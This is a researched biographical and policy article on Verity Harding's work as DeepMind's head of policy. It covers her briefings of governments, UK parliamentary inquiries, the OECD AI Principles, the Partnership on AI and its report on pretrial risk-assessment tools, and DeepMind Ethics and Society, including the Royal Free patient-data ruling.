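# Verity Harding's work as DeepMind's global head of policy

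## The job and DeepMind's dealings with governments

Verity Harding is a British technology policy specialist. In April 2016 she became the first global head of policy at DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, and she held the post for at least four years. A company's policy team explains its technology to governments, answers their questions and gives them the company's view on possible rules. During that time Harding also helped to start the Partnership on AI, a body that DeepMind formed with rival companies, and co-led DeepMind Ethics and Society, a research unit there. She now directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge.

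DeepMind began as a start-up in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, says DeepMind cited access to computing power as a reason for selling. DeepMind remained a separate entity inside Google until 2023, when Google merged it with another of its research groups, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. AI Now doubts that the laboratory was ever truly independent, because its early history owed so much to American venture capital. Google's ownership made Harding's job a little awkward, because the governments she dealt with on DeepMind's behalf were also dealing with Google over privacy and competition.

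### Harding's route to the job, and when it ended

Harding was a special adviser, a political appointee who serves one minister, to Nick Clegg, Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015. She specialised in national security, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*, a biography from her present employer. In 2013 she moved to Google, where she became head of security policy in Europe. According to the University of Cambridge, she worked in that role on online extremism and encryption, both subjects of long-running disputes between technology companies and interior ministries.

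Harding joined DeepMind a month after AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. In *Beware the Squirrel*, Harding (2023) remembers the period as a first wave of AI hype, with a "dizzying" number of think pieces, reports and government roundtables. Politicians wanted somebody to tell them what was going on. In 2017 Xi Jinping announced that China should lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

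Sources disagree about when Harding stopped being head of policy. *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), a WIRED interview, dates the job from 2016 to 2020. *Verity Harding*, a page from the speakers' bureau WSB, gives 2016 to 2021, and Harding wrote in May 2023 that she had left "a couple of years ago", which also points to 2021. An undated page from Jesus College, Cambridge, also titled *Verity Harding*, suggests that both dates could be right. It describes her as a research associate on secondment from DeepMind, "where she was" head of the team, so she probably gave up the team in 2020 and left the company in 2021. This doesn't explain why the University of Cambridge credits her with a decade at Google's parent company, Alphabet, since 2013 to 2021 is eight years.

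The biographies also differ on which teams she created. Jesus College says Harding founded the "Policy and Partnerships team", which it calls a research and engagement unit, while the Bennett School says she co-founded the company's policy, ethics and socio-technical teams. Jesus College describes the policy team in words close to those DeepMind used to describe its ethics research unit to the House of Lords in 2017, so perhaps the two were not clearly separated.

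### Briefing political leaders

Much of the work was explaining the technology to politicians and officials. When a laboratory produces a result such as AlphaGo, ministers and officials read about it in the newspapers, and the policy team meets them to explain what the system does, what it can't do and what might come next. Harding told Khalili that the job was "to try to help political leaders to understand the technology". The team's message about rules was that the technology was exciting, but some of it was worrying, and countries would handle the worrying parts better by working together.

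Khalili writes that Harding briefed politicians "from Barack Obama to Emmanuel Macron". This is a journalist's summary, written up to ten years later, and it gives no dates or places. Obama left office in January 2017, nine months after Harding started, so if she briefed him as president, she did so within those nine months. Khalili does not report what she told either man or whether he acted on it, so the names show only how senior the people she had access to were.

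A briefer also chooses what to stress. In her 2023 essay, Harding dismisses the idea that AI will slip out of control and kill everyone, a story she had been watching people tell "since at least 2016". Someone who thinks that way will steer a minister towards more immediate problems. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI similarly called the real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, although nothing connects that judgment to Harding.

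### Evidence to Parliament

Parliamentary inquiries are much better documented. A select committee asks for written evidence, questions witnesses in public, sometimes goes on visits, and then publishes recommendations, and the government replies to them. According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the Commons inquiry into robotics and AI opened on 22 March 2016, so it was already running when Harding arrived.

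DeepMind sent written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. It told the MPs to expect new areas of economic activity and employment, and said some kinds of work and skill would matter less. Its plainest request was to give present and future workers digital skills, particularly in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which it called one of the "most important steps". It also raised the possible use of AI in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and the possible effect on global stability. The committee cites the submission under the company's name alone, so Harding's part in it, if any, is unknown.

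On 6 June 2016 three members of the committee visited DeepMind's offices in King's Cross. Two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, showed them AlphaGo and the company's health work and took questions. Harding does not appear in the committee's note of the visit. DeepMind was not among the twelve witnesses who gave oral evidence, so there is no published transcript of its founders' answers, as there is for Microsoft's representative.

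On skills, the committee recommended what DeepMind had asked for. It told the government to publish its delayed Digital Strategy and to make education flexible enough for lifelong retraining. But Deloitte, the trade association techUK and a network of university roboticists had all said much the same, and the committee had already complained about digital skills in earlier reports. On weapons, the committee discussed the issue at some length but left it out of its eight numbered conclusions. On regulation, it thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, at the Alan Turing Institute, to work out principles and advise on any regulation needed. The passages it quoted against early regulation came from techUK and a robotics researcher.

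The House of Lords set up its own committee in June 2017. Eight of its members visited DeepMind that September and met Hassabis, Suleyman and a clinical researcher; again, Harding is not listed. The note of the visit, printed in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), says, "It was a concern that the technology would be prematurely regulated". It doesn't specify whose concern this was, but the surrounding sentences are all about DeepMind's views. The group also discussed a kite mark, a label to show that an AI product had met an agreed standard, as a possible first step towards an industry-led framework.

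Seven months later the committee concluded that "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. This matches DeepMind's apparent worry, but it is weak evidence of the company's influence because many others also opposed a general AI law. They included academic lawyers, computer scientists, the Law Society and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group with no reason to favour Google. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, thought a new regulator would overlap with existing ones. The privacy campaign Big Brother Watch was among those who argued the other side, but the committee complained that few witnesses could tell it which specific regulation to consider.

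The committee wanted the government and the competition authority to review the "potential monopolisation of data" by big technology companies operating in Britain. It did not adopt the kite mark in that form, but it did recommend a voluntary, industry-run scheme to tell consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them. By December 2020 the Lords were less patient with general principles. They wanted ministers to stop deciding what the ethics were and start building them into systems, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020).

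### The OECD AI Principles

Expert groups were the other route into policy, and the best example is the one the OECD convened in 2018 to draft principles for AI. The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies that compares its members' policies and writes common standards for them. The group had more than fifty members from governments, companies, trade unions, campaign groups, universities and technical bodies. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai. Government delegates then negotiated a final text from the group's proposal.

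The University of Cambridge describes Harding as a member in 2018–19 of the OECD's "Network of AI Experts", which it says developed the principles. That name is slightly wrong: the AI Group of Experts drafted the principles, and the OECD launched its successor, the Network of Experts on AI, in 2020. Jesus College also lists Harding as a member of the Network, so she may well have sat on both. As one of fifty members of the earlier group, she would have commented on drafts and argued over wording. The biographies don't identify which words in the final text, if any, are hers.

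The OECD AI Principles have two halves. The first sets out five values for anyone who develops or runs AI systems:

- growth that includes everyone, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half makes five recommendations to governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and international cooperation. The text is not legally binding. The OECD's then 36 members and six other countries (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) adopted it on 22 May 2019. In June the G20, whose members include China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from it. This was an achievement for people who wanted AI handled internationally, because the United States and China had endorsed the same list of values, although the list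 was general enough that neither had to change anything.

The OECD has revised the text twice, both times well after Harding had left DeepMind. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system. The 2019 version referred to human-defined objectives and listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The new one allows for objectives that nobody has stated explicitly and adds "content" to the outputs, to cover systems that generate text or images. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, uses nearly the same definition as this voluntary standard to determine which systems it covers. The second revision, in May 2024, added references to misinformation and the environment, and a recommendation for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. By then 47 governments, counting the European Union as one, had signed up.

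### Informing governments or steering them

The argument for this kind of work starts with how little governments knew about AI. The Commons committee took up AI in 2016 because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. Geoff Mulgan, then head of the innovation charity Nesta, said that working out what needed doing was "currently no-one's job". A company that will answer questions is useful in that situation, even when the answers are minor. For example, newspapers had reported in the spring of 2016 that DeepMind had access to many hospital records, and the MPs learned at King's Cross that the kidney app at the centre of the story did not use AI.

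The same visit also supports the opposite argument. The controversy was about how much patient data DeepMind could see and whether patients had consented. The health item on the committee's list of topics for the day is about patient safety and doesn't mention data access. The list may be incomplete, and the committee did raise consent in its report. Still, a host has some control over the agenda, and two of the five members who agreed the final report had been on the tour.

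Stephen Muggleton, a professor at Imperial College London, told the same committee that companies like DeepMind were "hoovering up quality people". If laboratories hire the people who could have advised the state, they are partly responsible for the state's need for their briefings. Even honest briefings don't fix that. Publicly funded expertise would help, as would published transcripts of companies' briefings.

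AI Now makes a broader version of this case in its 2024 essay on British industrial policy. It treats DeepMind as a symbol of both Britain's strength in AI and its failure to compete at the frontier without American backing. Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers, it notes, drops from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent without DeepMind. AI Now argues that the government came to rely on expertise from industry because its own institutions were weak, and that Silicon Valley now decides the direction of AI development in Britain.

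Some of this is easy to verify. AI Now found a single mention of DeepMind in the parliamentary record for 2014, the year Google bought it. In the Lords debate of November 2018, Lord Giddens opened his remarks on the company by saying that it had "been mentioned plenty of times already" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). The citation figure is also decent evidence of dependence, though it measures frontier research, and AI Now itself criticises ministers for judging success by such narrow measures.

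AI Now calls the idea of an arms race the founding myth of British AI policy. Ministers' strategies support this with language about being at the forefront, but Parliament was more sceptical. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence dismissed vague claims about Britain "leading" in AI as unrealistic, and urged the country to steer the world away from an arms race. The causes AI Now names are mostly spending cuts, constant changes of minister and plan, a reluctance to block takeovers, and a shortage of British capital. All of them would have operated even if DeepMind had employed no policy advisers. AI Now's account of ownership and money is persuasive, but it gives little reason to think that Harding's team swayed British policy, and on the evidence of the two inquiries the team's effect looks modest.

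### The team since Harding

Jennifer Bernal, who had worked on media and intellectual property policy at Google, was at some point acting head of Policy and Partnerships. The OECD's undated profile *Jennifer Bernal* describes Bernal's work as supporting discussions with governments about new technologies and ensuring that DeepMind's research reflects the public interest in safe AI. By June 2026 the senior figure was Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs ("frontier" refers to the most capable models). On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Larter (2026) discuss DeepMind's partnerships with national governments, coordination between countries after a recent US-China summit, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models.

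The company now gives evidence on the record. In November 2023 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research, answered questions in public for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023). A year later Conor Griffin spoke for Google DeepMind to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, and the proceedings became *AI in Science* (2024).

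The bigger change is on the government's side. Britain now has an AI Security Institute with its own technical staff, and members of Parliament ask about particular models. In July 2025 one asked whether Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro had kept to the safety commitments the company made at a summit in Seoul. The minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with the developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Under a partnership with the government, Google DeepMind is also to share more technical information with the institute about what frontier systems can do and their effects in the real world, according to a minister's reply of February 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government can now test some of what it is told, though AI Now worries that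 the institute could end up as a provider of voluntary services to the companies it examines.

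## The Partnership on AI

DeepMind also tried to work out good practice with its competitors. On 28 September 2016, five months after Harding started, it joined Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in announcing the Partnership on AI. The Partnership's members include companies, campaign groups and academics, and it has no power to make law.

According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, research scientists at the companies had by then been talking for about a year, and had begun discussing a joint non-profit earlier in 2016. The conversations therefore started before Harding joined DeepMind. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and became one of the Partnership's first two chairs, explained the reasoning behind it in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. He said that a company with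 slightly better algorithms gets a lot more attention, which drives the whole industry to work faster, and that research on the social effects had fallen behind.

Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that the companies were also trying, at least in part, to defuse public concern. Horvitz and a Stanford student had just reviewed thirty years of *New York Times* articles on AI and found growing worry about loss of control, ethics and jobs, though coverage remained optimistic on balance.

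### Aims, money and board seats

According to the founding press release, reprinted in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, the Partnership aimed to improve public understanding of AI and formulate best practices. The founders also wanted an open forum for discussion. Members would research subjects including fairness, privacy and reliability, and publish their work under an open licence. The companies said the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". By April 2018, its goals included supporting socially useful AI projects.

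Members also accept eight tenets. Terah Lyons, the first executive director, submitted them to Congress with her evidence of April 2018 (Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). In short, members undertake to:

- try to make AI benefit and empower as many people as possible
- educate the public, listen to it and answer its questions
- keep research and dialogue on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications open
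- make AI research accountable to a broad range of people
- include business, so that the Partnership hears concerns specific to each field
- maximise AI's benefits and address its challenges
- make AI systems understandable to people
- build cooperation and trust among AI scientists

The sixth tenet has five parts, including a substantive commitment to oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. But the tenets include no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for checking whether members comply.

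The Partnership's first funding came from multi-year grants by the founding companies and Apple, which joined in January 2017. Each company member now makes an annual contribution, and foundations also give money. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the main corporate contributions go to general running costs, so that companies can't earmark them for particular projects. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show income of $7.5 million in 2017 and $10.2 million in 2018, of which the Partnership spent less than $4 million. It spent more than its income in every year from 2019 to 2023.

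The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. The January 2017 announcement, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), named six of each. The six independent directors came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation, a scientific society, a university, an economics institute and OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, which was represented by Dario Amodei. The 2018 tax filing lists six company directors and only three others, so either some seats were empty or the list is incomplete.

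Equal board seats matter less than they might seem to, because directors approve the overall strategy but not a project's conclusions. Neither Amazon nor the ACLU, for example, can use its seat to veto an unwelcome finding or toughen a weak one.

### What DeepMind and Harding did

DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was the other founding chair. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) names Suleyman and Horvitz as chairs and lists four other leaders, from IBM, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Suleyman also signed DeepMind's announcement, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), which does not mention Harding. Google and DeepMind alternate in a single board seat, which would explain why the January 2017 announcement lists Greg Corrado of Google in that seat, while the tax filings for 2017 and 2018 list Suleyman.

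The Bennett School's biography of Harding says she co-founded the Partnership, and a biography for the Women Now congress can be read as saying she did so in 2017. The Partnership launched in September 2016, but 2017 is the correct year for DeepMind's ethics unit, which appears in the same sentence. The date could also refer to the arrival of the Partnership's non-profit directors in 2017, which the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* treats as the point when it became a multi-stakeholder organisation. The same page credits the founding to "a group of AI researchers", and Harding was not an AI researcher. As a new head of policy, she may well have done much of the drafting and negotiating before the launch, but the announcements and press reports of September 2016 credit other people. The claim that she co-founded the Partnership therefore rests on the biographies.

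Her next role is much better documented. The Partnership's tax filings list Harding as an unpaid treasurer in 2017 and 2018, and as an officer in 2019 with her title cut off. She is absent from the 2020 filing, although Jesus College, Cambridge still calls her treasurer on a page written during her secondment there. The Partnership had nearly $14 million in net assets by the end of 2018.

Harding also co-chaired the working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI. Lyons told Congress that each working group had one chair from a company and one from a non-profit member. Harding's co-chair was Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. The group had 70 representatives from technology companies, universities and campaign groups, according to the Partnership on AI's *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London* (2018). It met in London in May 2018 and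 at Princeton that August.

The computer scientist Jeffrey Heer, a member of the group, described four unfinished projects in *The Partnership on AI* (2018). The group was writing introductory papers on fairness, transparency and accountability, collecting case studies, and setting up or endorsing technical contests. It also wanted to find out how communities usually left out of technology policy could have a say in it.

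### The report on risk assessment tools

The group's best-documented contribution was to a report on American criminal courts. Some of these courts use risk assessment tools when deciding whom to hold before trial. The tools are statistical models that turn facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, into a score for the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10, which would have abolished cash bail and required courts to use these tools.

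That November the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help write a statement to the state's Judicial Council. The work grew into a national study, *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which the Partnership published on 26 April 2019. It was the Partnership's first research report, according to VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings*.

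The Partnership's staff wrote the report, and between 30 and 40 member organisations suggested changes or wrote text. The opening page credits "particularly extensive input" from the members of Harding's working group. Alice Xiang, a researcher on the staff, declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed. Harding's group clearly had a large part in the report, but Harding's own contribution is unknown.

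Much of the argument is about data. A tool's accuracy is how often its predictions match the data its makers set aside for testing, which can be misleading. If 1 per cent of people will commit a violent crime, a model that predicts nobody will is 99 per cent accurate but identifies none of them. The authors care more about validity, which is whether the scores reflect the real world. No one has a full record of who commits crimes, so toolmakers use arrests instead. Police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, although the two groups use it at similar rates, so a model trained on those arrests partly reflects whom the police arrest. Data on missed court dates have a similar flaw because they don't distinguish defendants who fled from those who had no transport. Surveys of crime victims could help correct some of this, but the authors knew of no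 tool built that way.

The report sets out ten requirements. Three concern the data and the statistics, three concern how judges and other users understand the scores, and four concern governance, including outside scrutiny and audits after a tool is in use. The accompanying press release, the Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), told policymakers either to avoid the tools altogether for decisions to incarcerate or to find ways to meet the requirements. According to the report, it might be reasonable to use scores to release more people automatically, but a score alone should not keep anyone in jail without a prompt individual hearing.

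Members could not agree whether a better tool might one day justify detaining people based on their risk scores. Eckersley, who helped convene the authors, says in the note *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* that they did agree on the requirements.

The report was non-binding advice to legislatures and courts, and it warned readers not to take it as the view of any member. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a member organisation that works on technology and justice, said no American jurisdiction was close to meeting the ten requirements. Four days after publication, Arnold Ventures, a leading backer of the tools, released its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), which agreed with the principles but continued to defend risk assessment. Since both critics and backers of the tools could welcome the report,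 it probably didn't force either to do much.

### The argument over voluntary bodies

The case for the Partnership starts with how slowly laws are made. There was no general AI law in 2016, and the British committees that DeepMind dealt with thought it was too soon for one, but the companies were going to release products in the meantime. Horvitz's remark about competition is relevant because a company that takes extra care by itself may lose ground to its rivals, while a shared standard makes it easier for all of them to take care. Lawmakers can also draw on a voluntary text when they write binding law, as they later did with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

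Membership also gives campaign groups regular contact with the people who build AI systems. The research institute Data & Society (2017) joined because it believed that research on how people live with technology could influence its design as well as policy. Lyons told Congress that campaign groups find such unpaid work hard to sustain, and that the Partnership was preparing a programme to support them.

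The Partnership's harshest critic is a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was itself a member. The researcher wrote The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). In December 2018 the researcher and three colleagues objected to the draft statement for California. One colleague said it treated the use of risk scores as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another complained that non-profit members gave the Partnership legitimacy but had no power in it. They urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to leave the Partnership. Ito stayed in it, but privately told a financier, "they water down stuff we try to say". By the researcher's account, Ito and Suleyman agreed at a meeting in January 2019 that promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Ito recalled that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be more substantive. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's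 request for comment.

The quoted emails are good evidence that some members felt ignored, but the final report is tougher than the draft they complained about. It gives policymakers the option of not using the tools at all, and recommends that they compare the tools with other reforms as well as with human judges. The researcher dismisses the changes as a "meek concession" and says they came easily because none of the big companies in the Partnership sold tools of this kind.

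The article's larger charge is that technology companies promote ethics to steer governments away from bans and towards voluntary or mild rules. This is convincing as a description of the companies' interests, but less so as a charge that the Partnership delayed regulation. The one law the article discusses in detail would have required courts to use algorithms, and the Partnership argued for more caution.

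Facial recognition was a harder test for the Partnership because some members sold products that were at stake. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, both well-known suppliers of the technology, as well as the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans. In 2020 the Partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*.

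Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned that October after about a year as a member. It had joined with reservations, saying that ethics was only a first step and needed binding safeguards as well. Its resignation letter described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. Access Now said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult campaign groups systematically. It also said that members disagreed so much that the resulting publications were of little use to an organisation that wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric mass surveillance.

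Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed to "incremental choices" that companies had made, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency, Harding's old subject, but would not name the companies it had influenced. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

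Access Now has the stronger argument here. A large company gives up very little by entering a contest, and outsiders can't check the effect on companies that Lyons would not name. Amazon and Microsoft did suspend sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, but this was during the largest protests in the country's history, and Lyons did not credit the Partnership with the decision. A body that wants to keep both Amazon and Access Now as members will never call for a ban on something Amazon sells. It can still be useful on questions where no member has much to lose, and the bail report is a decent example.

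### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership has kept growing, from more than 50 members in April 2018 to more than 80 a year later and more than 100 when Access Now left. The Partnership's *Annual Report 24* (2025) lists 128 partners in 16 countries. The *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists about 140 names, including Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, the ACLU, the MIT Media Lab and AI Now. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, are not on the list, and neither is Anthropic, which Amodei went on to co-found. Companies provided 53 per cent of the Partnership's income in 2025 and philanthropy the rest.

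The Partnership's work now covers AI's effects on workers, synthetic media such as deepfakes, the use of AI inside companies, and public policy. Eighteen organisations that support its voluntary framework on synthetic media have submitted case studies. This goes further than the tenets required of members, because outsiders can read and judge the case studies. Fair, transparent and accountable AI is still one of five programme areas, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*, which records a $750,000 grant awarded in 2025 for a little over three years.

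The Partnership has also become more involved in regulation. In 2025 it worked on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can use to show that they meet the AI Act. It has studied how developers document the effects of their models after release. Its *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* lists "misaligned incentives" among the obstacles and recommends that policymakers explore where rules are needed.

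## The ethics research unit and DeepMind's public commitments

While helping to run the Partnership on AI, Harding also set up a research unit inside DeepMind. She and Sean Legassick, a policy adviser at the company, launched DeepMind Ethics and Society on 3 October 2017. Their announcement, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), carries her name, unlike DeepMind's evidence to Parliament, so it is a better guide to what she was willing to promise on the company's behalf.

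The post starts from the claim that technology "is not value neutral". The opposite view is that a technology is just a tool, and any harm is the fault of whoever misuses it. Harding and Legassick say technologists must take responsibility for the ethical and social effects of their work, and protections against harm must be built in from the beginning. They cite Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms, a kind of tool the Partnership reported on in 2019.

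Harding and Legassick also write in the post that all AI applications should remain under "meaningful human control", which requires people to keep real authority over what a system does. An official who approves hundreds of a system's recommendations a day without time to check them has only nominal control. Harding and Legassick don't define the phrase, and say that working out what it means in practice will take research. That is honest, but without a definition it was hard to show that DeepMind had broken the promise.

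### How the unit was meant to work

The unit had two aims. One was to give technologists practical help with ethics, and the other was to prepare society for the effects of AI and give it some say over them. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) lists its five principles: research should benefit society, rest on rigorous evidence, be open, draw on many disciplines and include a range of people. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017), openness also covered the unit's funding arrangements. The principles are mostly rules for doing good research, and they gave the unit no power over what DeepMind built or sold.

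The Verge (2017) reported that the unit began with eight full-time staff and planned to grow to about 25 within a year and to publish research from early 2018. Its academic partners were to include the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and AI Now, which later strongly criticized the industry's hold on British policy.

Six unpaid outside fellows would advise it. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) names them all:

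- Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for work on the risk of human extinction, a worry that Harding has since dismissed
- Diane Coyle, an economist at Manchester
- Edward Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who co-chaired Harding's working group at the Partnership
- Christiana Figueres, a climate change specialist
- James Manyika, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey
- Jeffrey Sachs, an economist and adviser to the United Nations

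The fellows were unpaid, so they did not depend on DeepMind for their income. But they had little leverage over the company beyond the embarrassment they could cause by resigning.

Harding's own position was more awkward because, according to her biographies, she was still head of policy. She was therefore responsible for putting the company's case to governments while co-leading a unit that promised to challenge the company's assumptions. Someone in that position can tell researchers which ethical questions ministers are asking, but also has a reason to prefer research that doesn't make dealing with ministers harder.

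IBTimes UK reported that the team had been in development for over 18 months, while AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) says 18 months. Counting back from the launch puts the start in April 2016, the month Harding arrived, or slightly earlier. She may have started the project almost immediately or taken over someone else's plan.

### Patient data at the Royal Free

Newspapers connected the launch with a dispute over hospital records. From late 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, a phone app that checks test results and alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury.

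On 3 July 2017, three months before the unit's launch, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The ICO said in *Royal Free* (2017) that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way, and that the trust should have been far more open with them. It asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. It did not impose a fine. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), thought a fine would have been hard to justify because the law allowed one only where substantial damage or distress was likely.

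The finding was against the hospital trust. Data protection law puts most of the responsibility on the "controller", the organisation that decides how personal data is used, and less on a "processor" that handles the data on its instructions. DeepMind was the processor. DeepMind's reply, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017), points this out but also admits fault. Mustafa Suleyman and Dominic King write that DeepMind underestimated the complexity of the National Health Service and its rules on data. They say of treating Streams as a tool for clinicians, when it should also have been accountable to patients and the public, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

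They listed as mistakes the lack of detail in the 2015 agreement with the trust and DeepMind's failure to publicise the work when it began. The company had since replaced the agreement, published its contracts with other hospital trusts and invited nine independent reviewers to examine its health work. A later audit, which DeepMind (2018) summarised, recommended continued checks on staff with remote access to the systems. The auditors also told the trust to cancel a January 2016 memorandum about services that DeepMind had then planned to develop.

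The medical privacy campaign medConfidential (2017) took the case to the Partnership on AI that October. It disputed public statements that the project had not involved AI, pointing to a research summary about using machine learning to predict how kidney injury worsens. MPs had also heard at King's Cross that the project had not involved AI. The statements and the summary could both be accurate if the app ran without AI while research on the same condition used it.

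Neither the ICO's statement nor DeepMind's reply mentions Harding, and nothing connects her to the hospital agreement, which dates from before she joined. Whether the dispute led to her unit is less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) links the two in its title, and TechCentral.ie thought the launch would help repair the company's image. If the preparation took 18 months, the unit can't have been a response to the ruling. But newspapers first reported on the records in the spring of 2016, around when that preparation would have begun, so the dispute may have shaped the unit from early on.

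Harding and Legassick do not mention Streams in their post, which is a pity, because it was the best example they had of a well-meant product whose makers had not thought enough about the people it affected.

### What the unit produced

The unit soon began holding public events. At one in 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and experts from Human Rights Watch, the campaign group Article 36 and the British armed forces discussed biased algorithms and limits on autonomous weapons, according to *2017* (2017), DeepMind's review of its year. The company later said on an undated page, *We want AI to benefit the world*, that it had given several universities unrestricted grants for work on AI ethics and had supported public discussions run by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science.

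The best-documented project is a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question and try to agree on an answer. The RSA, a British charity that promotes social change, ran it in 2018 and described it the following year in *Democratising decisions about technology*. DeepMind commissioned and funded the jury but had no part in designing or running it. In an interim report, the RSA thanks the Ethics and Society programme in particular and names Brittany Smith as its contact at DeepMind.

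A market research company recruited 29 people from across England and Wales, split roughly evenly between those who were positive, negative and neutral about technology. They met over four days between May and October, heard from 24 expert witnesses, and considered the question, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" Such systems make decisions about people or help someone else make them, with or without AI. The RSA also held two workshops with young men from ethnic minorities, because it expected a general jury to drown out their experience of subjects such as police facial recognition.

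The jurors' answers depended heavily on who would be using the system. They broadly supported its use in the health service, which they trusted, though they worried that health data might end up with insurers. They were open to letting a system decide on pay rises because they hoped it would be unbiased. They trusted the police much less, and were more worried about facial recognition. They wanted a person involved in significant decisions, and in many cases insisted that the system only make predictions and leave the decision to a trained professional. This is a more practical account of human control than the launch post gave. They also asked for outside audits, a legal right to an explanation and a right of appeal.

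Before the jury met, the RSA commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,074 British adults, which showed more hostility. Only 32 per cent knew that organisations used AI to make decisions, and 60 per cent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice. The RSA concluded in a press release that public engagement "could improve these numbers significantly". That conclusion suits an AI company, and it comes close to treating public opposition as a lack of information. The jury is weak evidence for it, because its members were not a strictly representative sample and RSA staff wrote the summaries on which the final report rests, although the jurors checked them.

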